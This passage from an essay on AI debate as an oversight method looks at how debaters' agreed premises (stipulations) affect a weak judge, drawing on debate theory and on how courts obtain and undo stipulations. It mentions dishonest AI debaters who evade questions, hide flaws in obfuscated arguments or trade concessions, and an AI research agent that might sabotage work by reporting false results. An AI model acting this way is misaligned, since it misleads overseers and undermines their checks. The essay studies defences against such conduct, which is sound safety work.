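Fuzzy human judgements create a further difficulty, because many small errors in the estimated probabilities could add up to a different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is. If no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion may change by at most K points. The number of human ratings needed grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol would require tens of millions of ratings for the disputed step. Nobody has tuned those constants for practical use, so the theorem shows how the number of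 ratings grows, not how many a real debate would need.

Alice faces the larger problem. An AI system may reach an answer through a short piece of reasoning that only another AI system can follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could check may be so much longer that no system could feasibly write it out. The debaters would then have to break the problem into parts and expand only some of them, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

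### Probabilities instead of acceptances

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only estimates the probability of each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. The next round divides up that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. If neither debater can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

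Bob can honestly say that each of the 1,000 premises is 99.9% likely to be true and that they are certainly not all true. Alice gains only in proportion to Bob's error. If she picks a premise at random, it is almost certainly true, in which case Bob's estimate was off by a tenth of a percentage point.

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can compete with Alice on average, with effort comparable to hers, even if she uses obfuscated arguments. "Comparable" still allows for a large constant, because their bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for the ten premises of the tutoring analysis. Under this protocol, Alice would do better to divide the analysis into two or three parts and then divide those again.

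Suppose instead that Alice is honest, all ten premises are true, and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob says that one premise is false but that he can't tell which, and he gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice knows that he is wrong, but she can show only that his estimate for a single premise was ten points too low. An honest estimator would respond to an obfuscated argument in the same way, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects Alice's argument in both.

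Alice can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, a conclusion that needs all ten has up to a 10% chance of being wrong. A conclusion that needs only a majority, when two thirds of the subclaims support it, has at most a 4% chance. A sound but unstable argument still loses, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't cause it to approve false answers. The original version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error in the July 2026 version.

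### What a safety case would have to assume

Stability is one of several conditions that developers would have to meet before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, who worked with the UK AI Security Institute, outlined one for an AI agent that carries out AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their outline trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and depends on five main assumptions:

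- During training, the debaters don't deliberately avoid strategies that would earn them a high reward.
- The debate protocol prevents obfuscated arguments from winning.
- The human judgements, or the model that imitates them, are reliable enough on the questions that debates end with.
- The arguments are stable.
- The setting is low-stakes, so a small number of errors can't cause great harm.

Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could yet make a strong case on this basis. They left a blank space for evidence of stability and didn't know how to guarantee that debaters would explore every good strategy.

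Two of the assumptions matter especially for stipulation. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over training, but systematic mistakes won't, and debaters who learn to satisfy a judge with a systematic error have no reason to challenge a premise the judge wrongly believes. The low-stakes assumption makes an occasional false agreement tolerable, because continued training can correct the agent before the errors add up. That would be little help to someone making a single decision with a list of stipulations that may include a false one.

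Buhl and colleagues also warn that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to catch an argument that uses one term in different senses in different subclaims.

### How sensitive the conclusion is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses immediately, or picks one of them at random for the next round.

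In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are sound and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. These are all on her list, and a sixth is a quarter of two thirds. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie by checking one paper at random from the list, even if he doesn't know which papers are weak. Ten such checks would catch at least one lie about 94% of the time.

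Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single false report would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. The rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive, even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues think one should be very suspicious of an argument that combines fuzzy human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong.

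Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (rho), measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. To calculate it, Bob gives every subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. He chooses the weights with the smallest sum that meets this condition, and that sum is ρ. He then picks a subclaim at random in proportion to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong make up at least 1 of the total weight ρ, so his chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ.

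The table applies this to four arguments. In the last, the claim that tutoring works holds only if the school's records are genuine and at least two of three separate tests show a gain. Alice says the records are genuine and all three tests show a gain.

| What Alice's conclusion rests on | Weights | ρ | Chance that one check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers, with a majority needed | 1/17 for each of the 66 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
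| 50 of 99 papers, with a majority needed | 1 for each of the 50 | 50 | at least 2% |
| Ten premises, all needed | 1 each | 10 | at least 10% |
| Genuine records and two of three tests | 1 for the records, ½ for each test | 2.5 | at least 40% |

A judge may not be able to tell whether a paper is sound, so Alice may have to divide that claim too. If she was wrong about the paper, at least one of her new subclaims must also be wrong, and Bob again has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one that is. The chance that he picks a false claim in all d rounds is therefore at least 1/ρᵈ, and if he does, the judge sees a plainly false statement. If ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the debate about 190 times would give a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the third level would take 970,299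 judgements.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under their assumptions. If every division of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the number of human judgements needed for a reliable verdict grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ. In the three-round example, a judge needs to make at least 58 judgements to be right 95% of the time. Wherever a judge tends to look, some set of errors that would overturn the conclusion lies mostly elsewhere. The result holds for each individual argument, even if the judge can see its whole structure and has an honest Bob to help.

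The guarantees are also stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They apply to each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

The limit applies only when Bob and the judge have no way to learn about a subclaim except by asking for human judgements. An able critic can often see which paper is weak, and will then do much better than someone checking at random. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit this in general. Their limit therefore describes the situation that obfuscated arguments create, where people can no longer use their knowledge of the subject to decide where to look.

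Sensitivity also matters in protocols without an opponent, such as the single-AI methods developed in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). Li and colleagues explain that one of these methods works when the result would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, which is a special case of low sensitivity.

### Which premises can go unexamined

A judge who accepts stipulations does not check the agreed premises. In the tutoring analysis, if exactly one of the ten premises is false, a judge who picks one at random will find it 10% of the time. If the debaters stipulate eight and the judge picks one of the other two, the chance rises to 50% when the false premise is still in dispute and falls to zero when it is among the eight. The conclusion depends on all ten premises, so one false stipulation is enough to undermine the argument, and the judge relies entirely on an honest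 debater to recognize the false premise and refuse to stipulate it.

Agreeing on a false premise does less harm when the argument can still hold with a few premises wrong. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim, and the debaters agree on some of the 66 without reading them. Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66 for her claim to fail. The table shows the worst case, in which she is wrong about every paper they agreed on and Bob checks one of the others at random.

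| Papers accepted unread | Wrong papers needed among the rest | Bob's chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 of 66 | 26% |
| 8 | 9 of 58 | 16% |
| 16 | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| 17 | 0 of 49 | 0% |

The debaters can safely accept up to 16 papers unread if Bob then examines the others thoroughly. But each paper they accept reduces the margin for error, and after 16 the argument is as fragile as the one that rested on 50 papers out of 99. If they accept a seventeenth, the conclusion could be false even though the papers Bob examines contain no errors.

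Before stipulating a premise, debaters should therefore ask what would happen to the conclusion if it were false. In the example with three tests, they could wrongly accept one test result and still reach the right answer, provided the other two were sound. But they would reach the wrong answer if they wrongly accepted the school's records, so that premise needs checking even if both sides firmly believe it. In a legal contract, almost every clause needs to be read, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note.

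This calculation depends on knowing how the premises combine. Li and colleagues' protocol requires everyone to agree at the start on a simple rule for combining them, such as "the claim is true if most of the papers support it", and the judge must be able to confirm that each division of a claim fits the rule. The theory thus supports stipulating early how the premises bear on the answer, while leaving the premises themselves open to challenge. For the tutoring analysis, the debaters would first agree that the conclusion fails if the record of the marks is false, and only then decide whether anyone needs to check the marks.

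## How courts obtain, enforce and undo stipulations

A list of stipulations is useful only if the debaters honestly say which premises they accept, and so far nothing in the proposed procedure makes them answer at all. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem. Opposing lawyers rarely want to help each other, but trials would take far too long if each side had to prove every date and signature. Legal systems therefore have rules that press each side to say what it accepts and then hold it to those answers.

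### Making the other side answer

The United States Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the federal government, has an unusually demanding rule. *Rule 91. Stipulations for Trial* requires the parties to stipulate every relevant matter on which they can agree or fairly should, including facts, opinions and the application of law to fact. A party can't refuse to stipulate a point merely because the other side would otherwise have to prove it. A party that accepts a fact but thinks it irrelevant must still stipulate it, but may note the objection. The parties write the stipulations in numbered paragraphs and normally file them before the trial starts.

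If one side won't cooperate, the other can ask the court to step in:

1. The party that wants the stipulation writes out its exact wording and gives its sources and reasons.
2. The court orders the other party to explain within 20 days why the matter should not count as admitted.
3. The response must separate what the party accepts from what it disputes, and give sources and reasons for the dispute.
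4. If the party doesn't respond, or responds evasively, the court deems the matter stipulated.

At this stage, the court decides only whether the parties have a genuine dispute. It doesn't weigh the evidence unless some of it is obviously not credible.

In the tutoring case, the defender might propose the second premise, that the two groups had similar scores beforehand, and cite the school's records. The attacker could accept it for the hundred pupils picked by the lottery but dispute it for the eighty who stayed, citing the earlier marks of those who left. If the attacker replied only that similarity is a complicated idea, the premise would stand as the defender wrote it.

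The matching debate rule would require a direct answer to each proposed premise, with reasons for any dispute, and would treat evasion as acceptance. It might have helped in OpenAI's physics debates, where dishonest debaters ignored questions or called them vague. But a Tax Court judge knows tax law, and a weak judge who doesn't know the subject of a debate may mistake a careful qualification for evasion. The rule could also harm the judge instead of the evasive debater. A taxpayer who ignores the court's order may end up paying more tax, but a false deemed stipulation in a debate misleads the judge.

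Under Federal Rule 36, which applies in ordinary civil cases in the federal courts, one party can ask the other to admit a list of statements without first going to a judge. Any statement that the other party doesn't answer or object to within 30 days counts as admitted. The admission holds only for the pending case, according to the official text in govinfo's *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* (2002). Under Maine's version of the rule, according to the drafters' notes published by the Maine Judicial Branch (2023), the answering party can't plead ignorance unless it has made a reasonable inquiry and gathered whatever information it can readily obtain. It also can't refuse to answer merely because it thinks the request raises a genuine issue for trial.

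A debate could copy this by letting each debater send the other a list of premises and treating any that go unanswered in the next turn as admitted. Some litigants admit things by accidentally missing the deadline, which AI debaters are unlikely to do. The duty to inquire is more useful, but it would need to change for debate. Rule 36 requires a party to inquire before saying it doesn't know, but lets it admit anything without checking, because a careless admission mostly hurts the party that makes it. Debaters should have to check before they accept a premise. For example, an attacker who has never compared the recorded marks with the exam papers would have to check a sample before agreeing that they match.

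### The price of an unreasonable denial

American litigants usually pay their own lawyers whether they win or lose, but Federal Rule 37(c)(2) makes an exception. If a party refuses to admit something under Rule 36 and its opponent later proves it true, the opponent can recover the reasonable cost of proving it, including lawyers' fees. The court must order the payment unless the request was improper, the point was not substantially important, or the refusing party had reasonable grounds to think it might win on the point or some other good reason to refuse. Maine's drafters thought this deterrent was strong enough that they stopped requiring parties to swear to their answers.

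In a debate with word limits, the closest equivalent would be to transfer words from one debater to the other. If the attacker denies that a lottery picked the pupils, and the defender spends 60 words proving that it did, the defender would get 60 extra words and the attacker would lose 60. A score penalty would also work, but only if developers build it into the reward during training. A company dislikes paying its opponent's lawyers even when the payment doesn't affect who wins, but a language model has no such prior interest in its word allowance.

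The size of the penalty needed also depends on how often the judge rules correctly on the denied premise. Suppose a dishonest debater gains 10 points by getting the judge to reject a true premise, and this works 20% of the time. The debater gains 2 points on average before penalties and is penalized in the other 80% of cases, so the penalty must exceed 2.5 points for the denial to lose points on average. If the judge is wrong half the time, the penalty must exceed 10 points. But an honest debater who denies a false premise before that judge faces the same odds, so a penalty that large would also deter honest objections.

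The exception for reasonable grounds softens this, because a debater with a respectable case would face no penalty. It also gives the judge another hard question, since telling a respectable case from a specious one takes some knowledge of the subject.

### Experts who have to list their disagreements

Technical disputes in English courts often depend on the evidence of two opposed experts. Under Civil Procedure Rule 35.12, the court can order the experts to discuss the case and then write a statement for the judge. The statement lists the issues on which they agree and disagree, and summarises their reasons for disagreeing.

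Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction on expert evidence, the experts' role is to "agree and narrow issues", not to settle the case. They must also say what could be done to resolve the remaining disagreements and point out any material issues that nobody has raised. Lawyers normally stay away, and the experts don't need their clients' permission to sign. An expert who has significantly changed an opinion must add a note explaining why. The experts' discussions can't be mentioned at trial unless the parties agree, so an expert can try out a concession without hearing it quoted in court.

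An agreement between the two experts doesn't bind the parties unless the parties expressly accept it. A judge will probably give it a lot of weight anyway, but a party that thinks both experts are wrong can still say so.

The court can then hear the experts together, a procedure known as concurrent evidence. The disagreements in their statement form the agenda. The judge asks each expert in turn for a view on an issue and may invite them to question each other. The lawyers can then ask their own questions, including about anything the discussion left out.

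Two statisticians who examined the tutoring analysis this way might agree about the lottery, disagree about the dropouts, and add that nobody had checked whether the two groups had equally good classroom teachers. The duty to point out new issues thus puts unstated assumptions on the record.

A debate could imitate this by having other copies of the two models, which get no reward for winning, write the joint statement before the argument begins. But English experts owe a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the client, and they risk proceedings for contempt if they sign a false statement without honestly believing it. A copy of a model has no licence or reputation to lose. Two copies that share a blind spot would also confidently include the same error in their joint statement. The English rule on binding force is therefore sensible to copy, because it lets the judge use the agreement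 as evidence without having to treat it as true.

Joint statements don't always narrow the dispute, even between professionals. St John's Chambers' *Part 35 and the Experts’ Joint Statement* (2019) describes three cases that went wrong. In one, the experts were suspected of deliberately failing to do the exercise properly. Another, *BDW Trading v Integral Geotechnique* (2018), suggested that experts may simply not understand their professional duties. In *Saunders v Central Manchester University Hospitals* (2018), the judge complained that the experts' 60-page joint statement did nothing to narrow the issues. In a debate, a word limit would at least prevent statements of that length.

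### A stipulation that decided a Supreme Court case

*Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010) shows how much a stipulation can matter. Hastings College of the Law, a public law school in San Francisco, gave recognised student groups money and the use of its name and facilities. According to Justia's *Christian Legal Soc. v. Martinez* (2010), groups had to follow a policy against discrimination on grounds that included religion and sexual orientation to be recognised. The Christian Legal Society (CLS) wanted to limit membership to people who shared its beliefs, including those about sexual conduct. Hastings refused to recognise it, and CLS sued.

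The case depended on what Hastings's policy was. A policy that banned only certain kinds of discrimination would let a political club require its members to share its politics, but forbid a religious club to require its members to share its religion. CLS could then argue that the school had singled out religious groups. An "all-comers" policy, under which every group must admit every student, is much easier to defend. In the lower court, CLS had stipulated that Hastings had an all-comers policy.

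CLS argued before the US Supreme Court that the real policy was narrower, citing Hastings's formal answer to the lawsuit. In the oral argument recorded in *Christian Legal Society Chapter v. Martinez*, Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that "we do have the problem of the stipulation", which he said made clear that Democrats and Republicans could join each other's clubs. The Court upheld the all-comers policy by five votes to four and didn't decide whether the narrower one would have been lawful. According to a Harvard law journal's account, *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2013), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that litigants are entitled to have their case tried on the assumption that stipulated facts are established, so CLS couldn't escape the consequences of its own stipulation.

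SCOTUSblog's *A fatal stipulation* suggests that CLS might otherwise have won a ruling that expanded religious groups' rights. In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Limited Designated Public Forum*, Dorf (2010) wondered what CLS's lawyers had been thinking. Dorf noted that they also conceded, at oral argument, that the school's programme was a "limited public forum", a legal category that gives the government more room to restrict who takes part.

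The dissenting justices thought the record showed that Hastings had applied a different policy. If they were right, the majority's careful answer concerned a policy that hadn't been the reason for the refusal. Similarly, if both debaters in the tutoring case wrongly stipulated that the analysis compared all hundred tutored pupils with the comparison group, the judge could reason without error and still approve an analysis that nobody had carried out.

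A court can accept this more easily than someone using debate for oversight can. CLS chose its lawyers and agreed to the stipulation, Hastings relied on it, and changing the facts on appeal would have been unfair to Hastings. Someone who asks two AI systems to debate whether an analysis is sound owes them no such fairness, so the judge in that debate should follow the record when it contradicts a stipulation.

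A stipulation binds the parties only to what it says. CLS had agreed on what the policy was, but not that Hastings enforced it evenly. The Supreme Court therefore let the court of appeals consider whether Hastings had used the policy selectively against CLS, if CLS had properly raised the point earlier. The court of appeals held that CLS had not.

### Withdrawing an agreement

Courts are reluctant to release parties from stipulations. The US Tax Court treats a stipulation as a conclusive admission and lets a party change or contradict it only "if justice requires". The original Federal Rule 16, which covered judges' meetings with lawyers before trial, was stricter. The agreements the judge recorded at such a meeting controlled the rest of the case unless a change was needed to prevent "manifest injustice", according to the text of the rule that *An Experimental Examination of Pretrial Conference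 Techniques* (Walker and Thibaut, 1970) reproduces.

Rule 36 gives a more definite test for withdrawing admissions. The court may allow a withdrawal if it would help decide the case on its merits and wouldn't unfairly harm the party that obtained the admission. The drafting committee's note, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 37*, explains that admissions have to bind because a party that can't depend on one must keep preparing to prove the same point, so the admission saves no work. But the committee also wanted courts to decide cases on their merits, so it protected only justified reliance.

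Debates can let participants withdraw concessions more freely than courts do. A litigant who relied on an admission for a year may find that the witness has died or the documents have disappeared, while a debater whose opponent withdraws a concession usually needs only another turn and some extra words. Letting debaters withdraw a concession once they name a fault in the premise would therefore do little harm, provided the opponent gets room to reply.

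All these rules depend on somebody wanting to withdraw. In court, the party that a mistaken stipulation would harm has a strong reason to ask. When two debaters share a mistake, neither notices it, so the judge needs the power to reopen an agreed premise without being asked. The Tax Court has a similar power. As it explained in *Cal-Maine Foods v. Commissioner* (1989), it may disregard a stipulation that the record clearly contradicts. This helps only if the record contains the contradicting evidence, which is one reason to keep the material on which the debaters agreed.

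### Agreements about the law

Parties can stipulate facts, but the Supreme Court held in *Swift & Co. v. Hocking Valley Railway Co.* (1917) that an agreement between lawyers on a question of law doesn't bind the court. A ruling on the law affects later litigants who had no part in the agreement, so two parties can't be allowed to settle the law between themselves.

Applying the law to the facts lies in between. Both Rule 36 and the Tax Court's rule let parties agree, for example, that a driver was working for an employer at the time of an accident, even though that depends partly on what the law counts as working. It can be unclear whether a stipulation concedes a fact or a legal point. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), a web designer who objected to making wedding websites for same-sex couples won on free speech grounds after Colorado stipulated that the designer's work was expressive.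 Colorado may have thought it was agreeing only that websites contain words and pictures. *On Stipulations and Expressiveness*, a response to the decision, criticizes the majority for turning "very banal" factual stipulations into legal concessions.

The corresponding debate rule would let debaters agree on facts but leave the judge to decide the meaning of the question and the standard for answering it. For example, they couldn't stipulate that "test scores" means marks on a test copied from the tutors' exercises. The judge would also have to approve any rule they proposed for combining the premises.

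A weak judge differs most from a real judge on this point. A court is supposed to know the law better than the parties do, or at least be able to look it up. A weak judge can still insist on deciding what the question means, but will need the debaters' help before ruling on how the premises combine.

### The New Jersey experiment

Legal rules show what experienced people expected to work, and they expected a lot from the pretrial conference. The judge meets the lawyers before trial to identify the issues and obtain admissions. Walker and Thibaut recount that Edson Sunderland, a law professor, recommended the conference to American judges and lawyers in 1937. A court in Detroit had required such conferences since 1929 and had disposed of many cases that way. One judge later called pretrial "the salvation of the administration of justice in the Twentieth Century". By 1970, another judge thought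 it wasted time and money in most cases.

In 1948 New Jersey made pretrial conferences compulsory in all civil cases. *Devising Procedures that are Civil to Promote Justice that is Civilized* (Rosenberg 1971), a lecture by the Columbia University law professor Maurice Rosenberg, describes what followed. In 1959 the state's trial lawyers campaigned to abolish the conferences in accident cases, arguing that they achieved nothing. The chief justice asked Rosenberg's research project to investigate, and its researchers persuaded the court to run a controlled experiment on real cases.

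*Rosenberg* (Rabin, 1965), a review of the resulting book, describes the study's design. The study covered about 3,000 personal injury cases. A conference remained compulsory in roughly 1,500 of them. In the other 1,500, the court held one only if a lawyer asked, and lawyers asked in about half. The conferences were meant to improve trials by narrowing the issues and encouraging stipulations, not to produce settlements. They are closer to the proposal for AI debate than anything else courts have tested on this scale.

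Compulsory conferences didn't shorten trials or lead more cases to settle. The average conference took twenty minutes of a judge's time, so the compulsory system used more judicial time to dispose of the same number of cases. That doesn't include the time lawyers spent preparing and then waiting in the courthouse. Defence lawyers usually charged insurers $75 for each conference. After the study, New Jersey stopped requiring conferences in car accident cases.

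Rosenberg also asked the judges and lawyers in each trial how well the two sides had presented the case. The table gives the percentage of trials that met each standard. The first two columns compare the groups that the experiment created, and the last two split the optional group by what the lawyers chose.

| Standard | Conference compulsory | Conference optional | Optional, none held | Optional, one held |
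|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides well prepared | 85% | 84% | 85% | 81% |
| Theories clearly brought out | 94% | 90% | 92% | 88% |
| Issues emerged clearly | 91% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| No evidence on irrelevant or undisputed issues | 82% | 77% | 73% | 81% |
| No repetitive evidence | 82% | 79% | 80% | 79% |
| No essential evidence missing | 83% | 73% | 77% | 66% |

The compulsory group did better on every standard, though usually by only a few points. The fourth row comes closest to measuring what stipulation is supposed to do. About 82% of trials in the compulsory group avoided evidence on irrelevant or undisputed points, compared with 77% in the optional group. Yet the trials were no shorter, so dropping some unnecessary evidence apparently didn't save measurable time.

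The largest difference, in the last row, concerns completeness, not narrowing. Perhaps meeting the judge beforehand reminded lawyers of what they still had to prove. If so, the discussion helped more than the resulting agreements did, and debaters might benefit from discussing the premises even if they stipulated none of them.

Rabin doubted these ratings, with good reason. The judges and lawyers who gave them knew whether there had been a conference, and many presumably already had an opinion about conferences. Nobody checked whether different observers would rate the same trial alike. Within the optional group, trials without a conference did better on four of the six standards than trials with one. Lawyers may have asked for conferences in harder cases, but Rosenberg had considered and rejected the idea that the other cases were easier to try well.

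The last row also looks odd. If a conference had the same effect whether a lawyer asked for it or the court imposed it, the trials in the compulsory group whose lawyers would have asked for one should have scored about 66%. For the whole group to reach 83%, the others would have needed to score between 93% and 100%, depending on how the cases divided, compared with 77% without a conference. That is a suspiciously large effect for a twenty-minute meeting. The findings on settlement and trial length are more trustworthy because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

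Rosenberg saw these standards as signs that a fair court would probably reach the right decision. They don't show that it did, because nobody can independently check the right decision in a car accident case. Researchers who test AI debate can use questions with known answers and measure accuracy directly. Rabin also suspected that conferences would do more in less routine cases, since the issues in an ordinary injury claim may be hard to narrow much. The tutoring analysis offers more to narrow, because only two of its ten premises are in dispute.

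The results on time don't transfer neatly to AI debate either. A court can't halve a trial's length just because the parties have agreed on half the facts, but the designers of a debate can set any word limit. They could therefore guarantee the time saving that wasn't found in New Jersey, though they would have to check that the judge hadn't become less accurate.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how to run a good conference. Walker and Thibaut report that Rosenberg's team watched 105 conferences led by 18 judges, hoping to find out which techniques worked. The team couldn't connect what the judges did to the results.

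### When narrowing turns into settlement

A Canadian experiment found a much larger effect, but its conferences had a different purpose. Stevenson, Watson and Weissman (1977), in *The Impact of Pretrial Conferences*, randomly assigned civil cases in Toronto to have a conference or not. The judge acted as a mediator, pointing out the strengths and weaknesses of each side and predicting the result of a trial. Among the first 161 cases available for analysis, 86.4% of those with a conference settled, compared with 68.8% of those without. A trial had to be started in 27.2% of the cases with a conference, compared with 50% of those without.

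Stevenson and colleagues were cautious about their interim results because the procedure was new in that court and the four judges who ran the conferences had been chosen partly for their enthusiasm. New Jersey had used 49 judges, and lawyers there had lived with conferences for more than a decade. This may explain some of the difference between the two experiments, but their aims also differed. The Toronto judges were trying to end cases, whereas New Jersey's were mainly supposed to prepare them for trial.

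Fewer trials are a success for a court because the parties to a lawsuit are usually entitled to give up their own claims. Settling saves them money and lets a court with a long waiting list hear another case. But when AI debaters settle, both recommend the same answer and the judge never sees it tested, so AI debate can copy little from the conferences that worked best in court.

Litigants can also concede one issue in return for another. In a simulation by Walker and Thibaut, law students and recent graduates represented two brothers, David and Fred, who had to divide five pieces of land. Each lawyer had a table showing how many points the client gave to each possible division. In one version, David gained 100 points if he got the whole of the second piece, and Fred lost only 60. The fourth piece had the same values with the brothers reversed. If David gave up the fourth piece in return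 for the second, each brother gained 40 points.

This is a good bargain for the brothers, but debaters who did the same would give the judge worse information. The attacker in the tutoring case might accept the marking if the defender accepted the objection to the test. The judge would see two agreed premises, but neither acceptance would reflect anything a debater had found out. A debate rule should therefore forbid conditional acceptances and require a separate reason for each acceptance, which lawyers negotiating over land don't have to give.

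## What the decision-maker loses when facts are agreed in advance

The US Tax Court expects both sides to stipulate whatever they fairly can, but a prosecutor in an American criminal trial may usually refuse a stipulation and prove the point with evidence. The right to refuse matters because evidence often does more than prove the one fact a lawyer offers it for. The best-known explanation of this is in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a US Supreme Court case that the prosecution lost.

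### One man's earlier conviction

Johnny Lynn Old Chief was arrested in 1993 after a fight in which somebody fired a gun. Prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a firearm in a violent crime, and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. For the third charge, they had to prove an earlier conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and Old Chief had one for an assault that caused serious injury. Old Chief feared that jurors who learned of the assault would assume he had done the same thing again, so he offered to stipulate only that he had a qualifying conviction. The prosecutor refused, and the trial judge sided with the prosecutor, ruling, "If he doesn't want to stipulate, he doesn't have to." The jury saw the record of the earlier assault and found Old Chief guilty on every count.

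Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, accepted that defendants can't normally stipulate evidence away. One piece of evidence may support several points, as when a witness who describes a shooting to prove who fired also reveals the motive. Vivid evidence also shows jurors why the crime matters, which may help them with the hard duty of sending someone to prison. And jurors expect certain kinds of proof, such as a gun when the charge involves one. Souter thought that interrupting the witnesses' story to read out a stipulation might be like telling jurors "never mind what's behind the door".

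Old Chief still won, by five votes to four. His earlier conviction was not part of the events of 1993, so a stipulation would not have left a gap in the account of the fight. Any qualifying felony met the legal requirement. The stipulation would therefore have given jurors everything they could properly use, while leaving out the detail that might lead them to convict him for being a violent man. Souter limited the ruling to proof that a defendant is a felon.

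Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, arguing that jurors might still wonder what the missing crime was, or why Old Chief couldn't own a gun when so many Americans do. She also quoted the usual instruction about stipulations in criminal trials, which lets jurors treat an agreed fact as proved but doesn't require them to.

Souter's point about evidence with several uses applies to AI debate, but his point about moral weight hardly does, since a judge needs no special resolve to find a fault in an analysis. The exception for Old Chief suggests when debaters can safely do without the evidence. Suppose the defender of the tutoring analysis offers a folder of grateful letters from pupils to prove that they attended their sessions. The letters might also persuade the judge that tutoring works, which they don't show, so an agreed attendance figure would be better. But the judge should keep the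 attendance register even if nobody disputes attendance, because it shows when the twenty leavers stopped coming, which may help to explain why they left.

### Jurors who decide by building a story

Souter's description of jurors resembles the story model, a theory the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s. In this theory, jurors arrange the evidence into an account of what happened, fill the gaps from their own knowledge, and choose the verdict that best fits it, rather than adding up the evidence item by item. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, explain that jurors trust a story more when it is coherent and covers most of the evidence, and less when a major part is missing or a rival story is just as good.

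Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested whether the ease of building a story changes verdicts. They played 130 students a taped summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in the order of the events or in the order in which the witnesses testified. The students chose between murder and not guilty. The table shows how many chose murder.

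| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The students all heard the same evidence, but the share who voted guilty ranged from 31% to 78% depending on the order in which they heard it. Each group had only about 30 students, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect is large.

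But the experiment changed the order of the evidence, not the amount. Lempert (2002), in *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda*, objected that the Court had treated the story model as an established truth. Nobody knew whether jurors notice a gap when a stipulation replaces a witness, or whether a detailed story persuades them more than a bare one with the same essential facts. An agreed fact that the judge has endorsed might even carry more weight than testimony from a witness who has faced hostile cross-examination.

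Lempert added that a good story can mislead, because people who hear most of a familiar story tend to remember parts that nobody told them. In Old Chief's case, one eyewitness claimed to have seen him with a gun and two swore that he had none. Jurors who knew about the earlier assault might have believed the one witness because that testimony fitted the story.

Later research gives the theory mixed support. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, reports a study in which 20 students thought aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative and three on the legal requirements, and only one of the 20 considered every requirement in the judge's instructions. But Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* summarises experiments from 2020 in which Engel and colleagues tested whether the evidence people hear first sets the story and so decides the verdict, and found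 that it didn't. This suggests that order matters in fewer situations than the large effect Pennington and Hastie found in 1987 implies. It doesn't contradict their result, because they always put the prosecution first and varied the order within each side's case.

The story model also gives a reason to narrow a debate. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that a consistent, plausible story leads jurors to give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference. A debate about one premise makes the judge examine both. The research therefore provides fairly good evidence that people judge an account as a whole, but little evidence about whether stipulations make their verdicts worse.

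### Marking a premise as agreed or removing it

Debaters who stipulate a premise can mark it as agreed, stop arguing about it, and leave its evidence in the record. Or they can remove the evidence, so that the judge reads only the disputed claim and perhaps a bare sentence for each agreed premise. Both designs save the debaters the same number of words, but the judge can check the agreed premises only if their evidence stays in the record.

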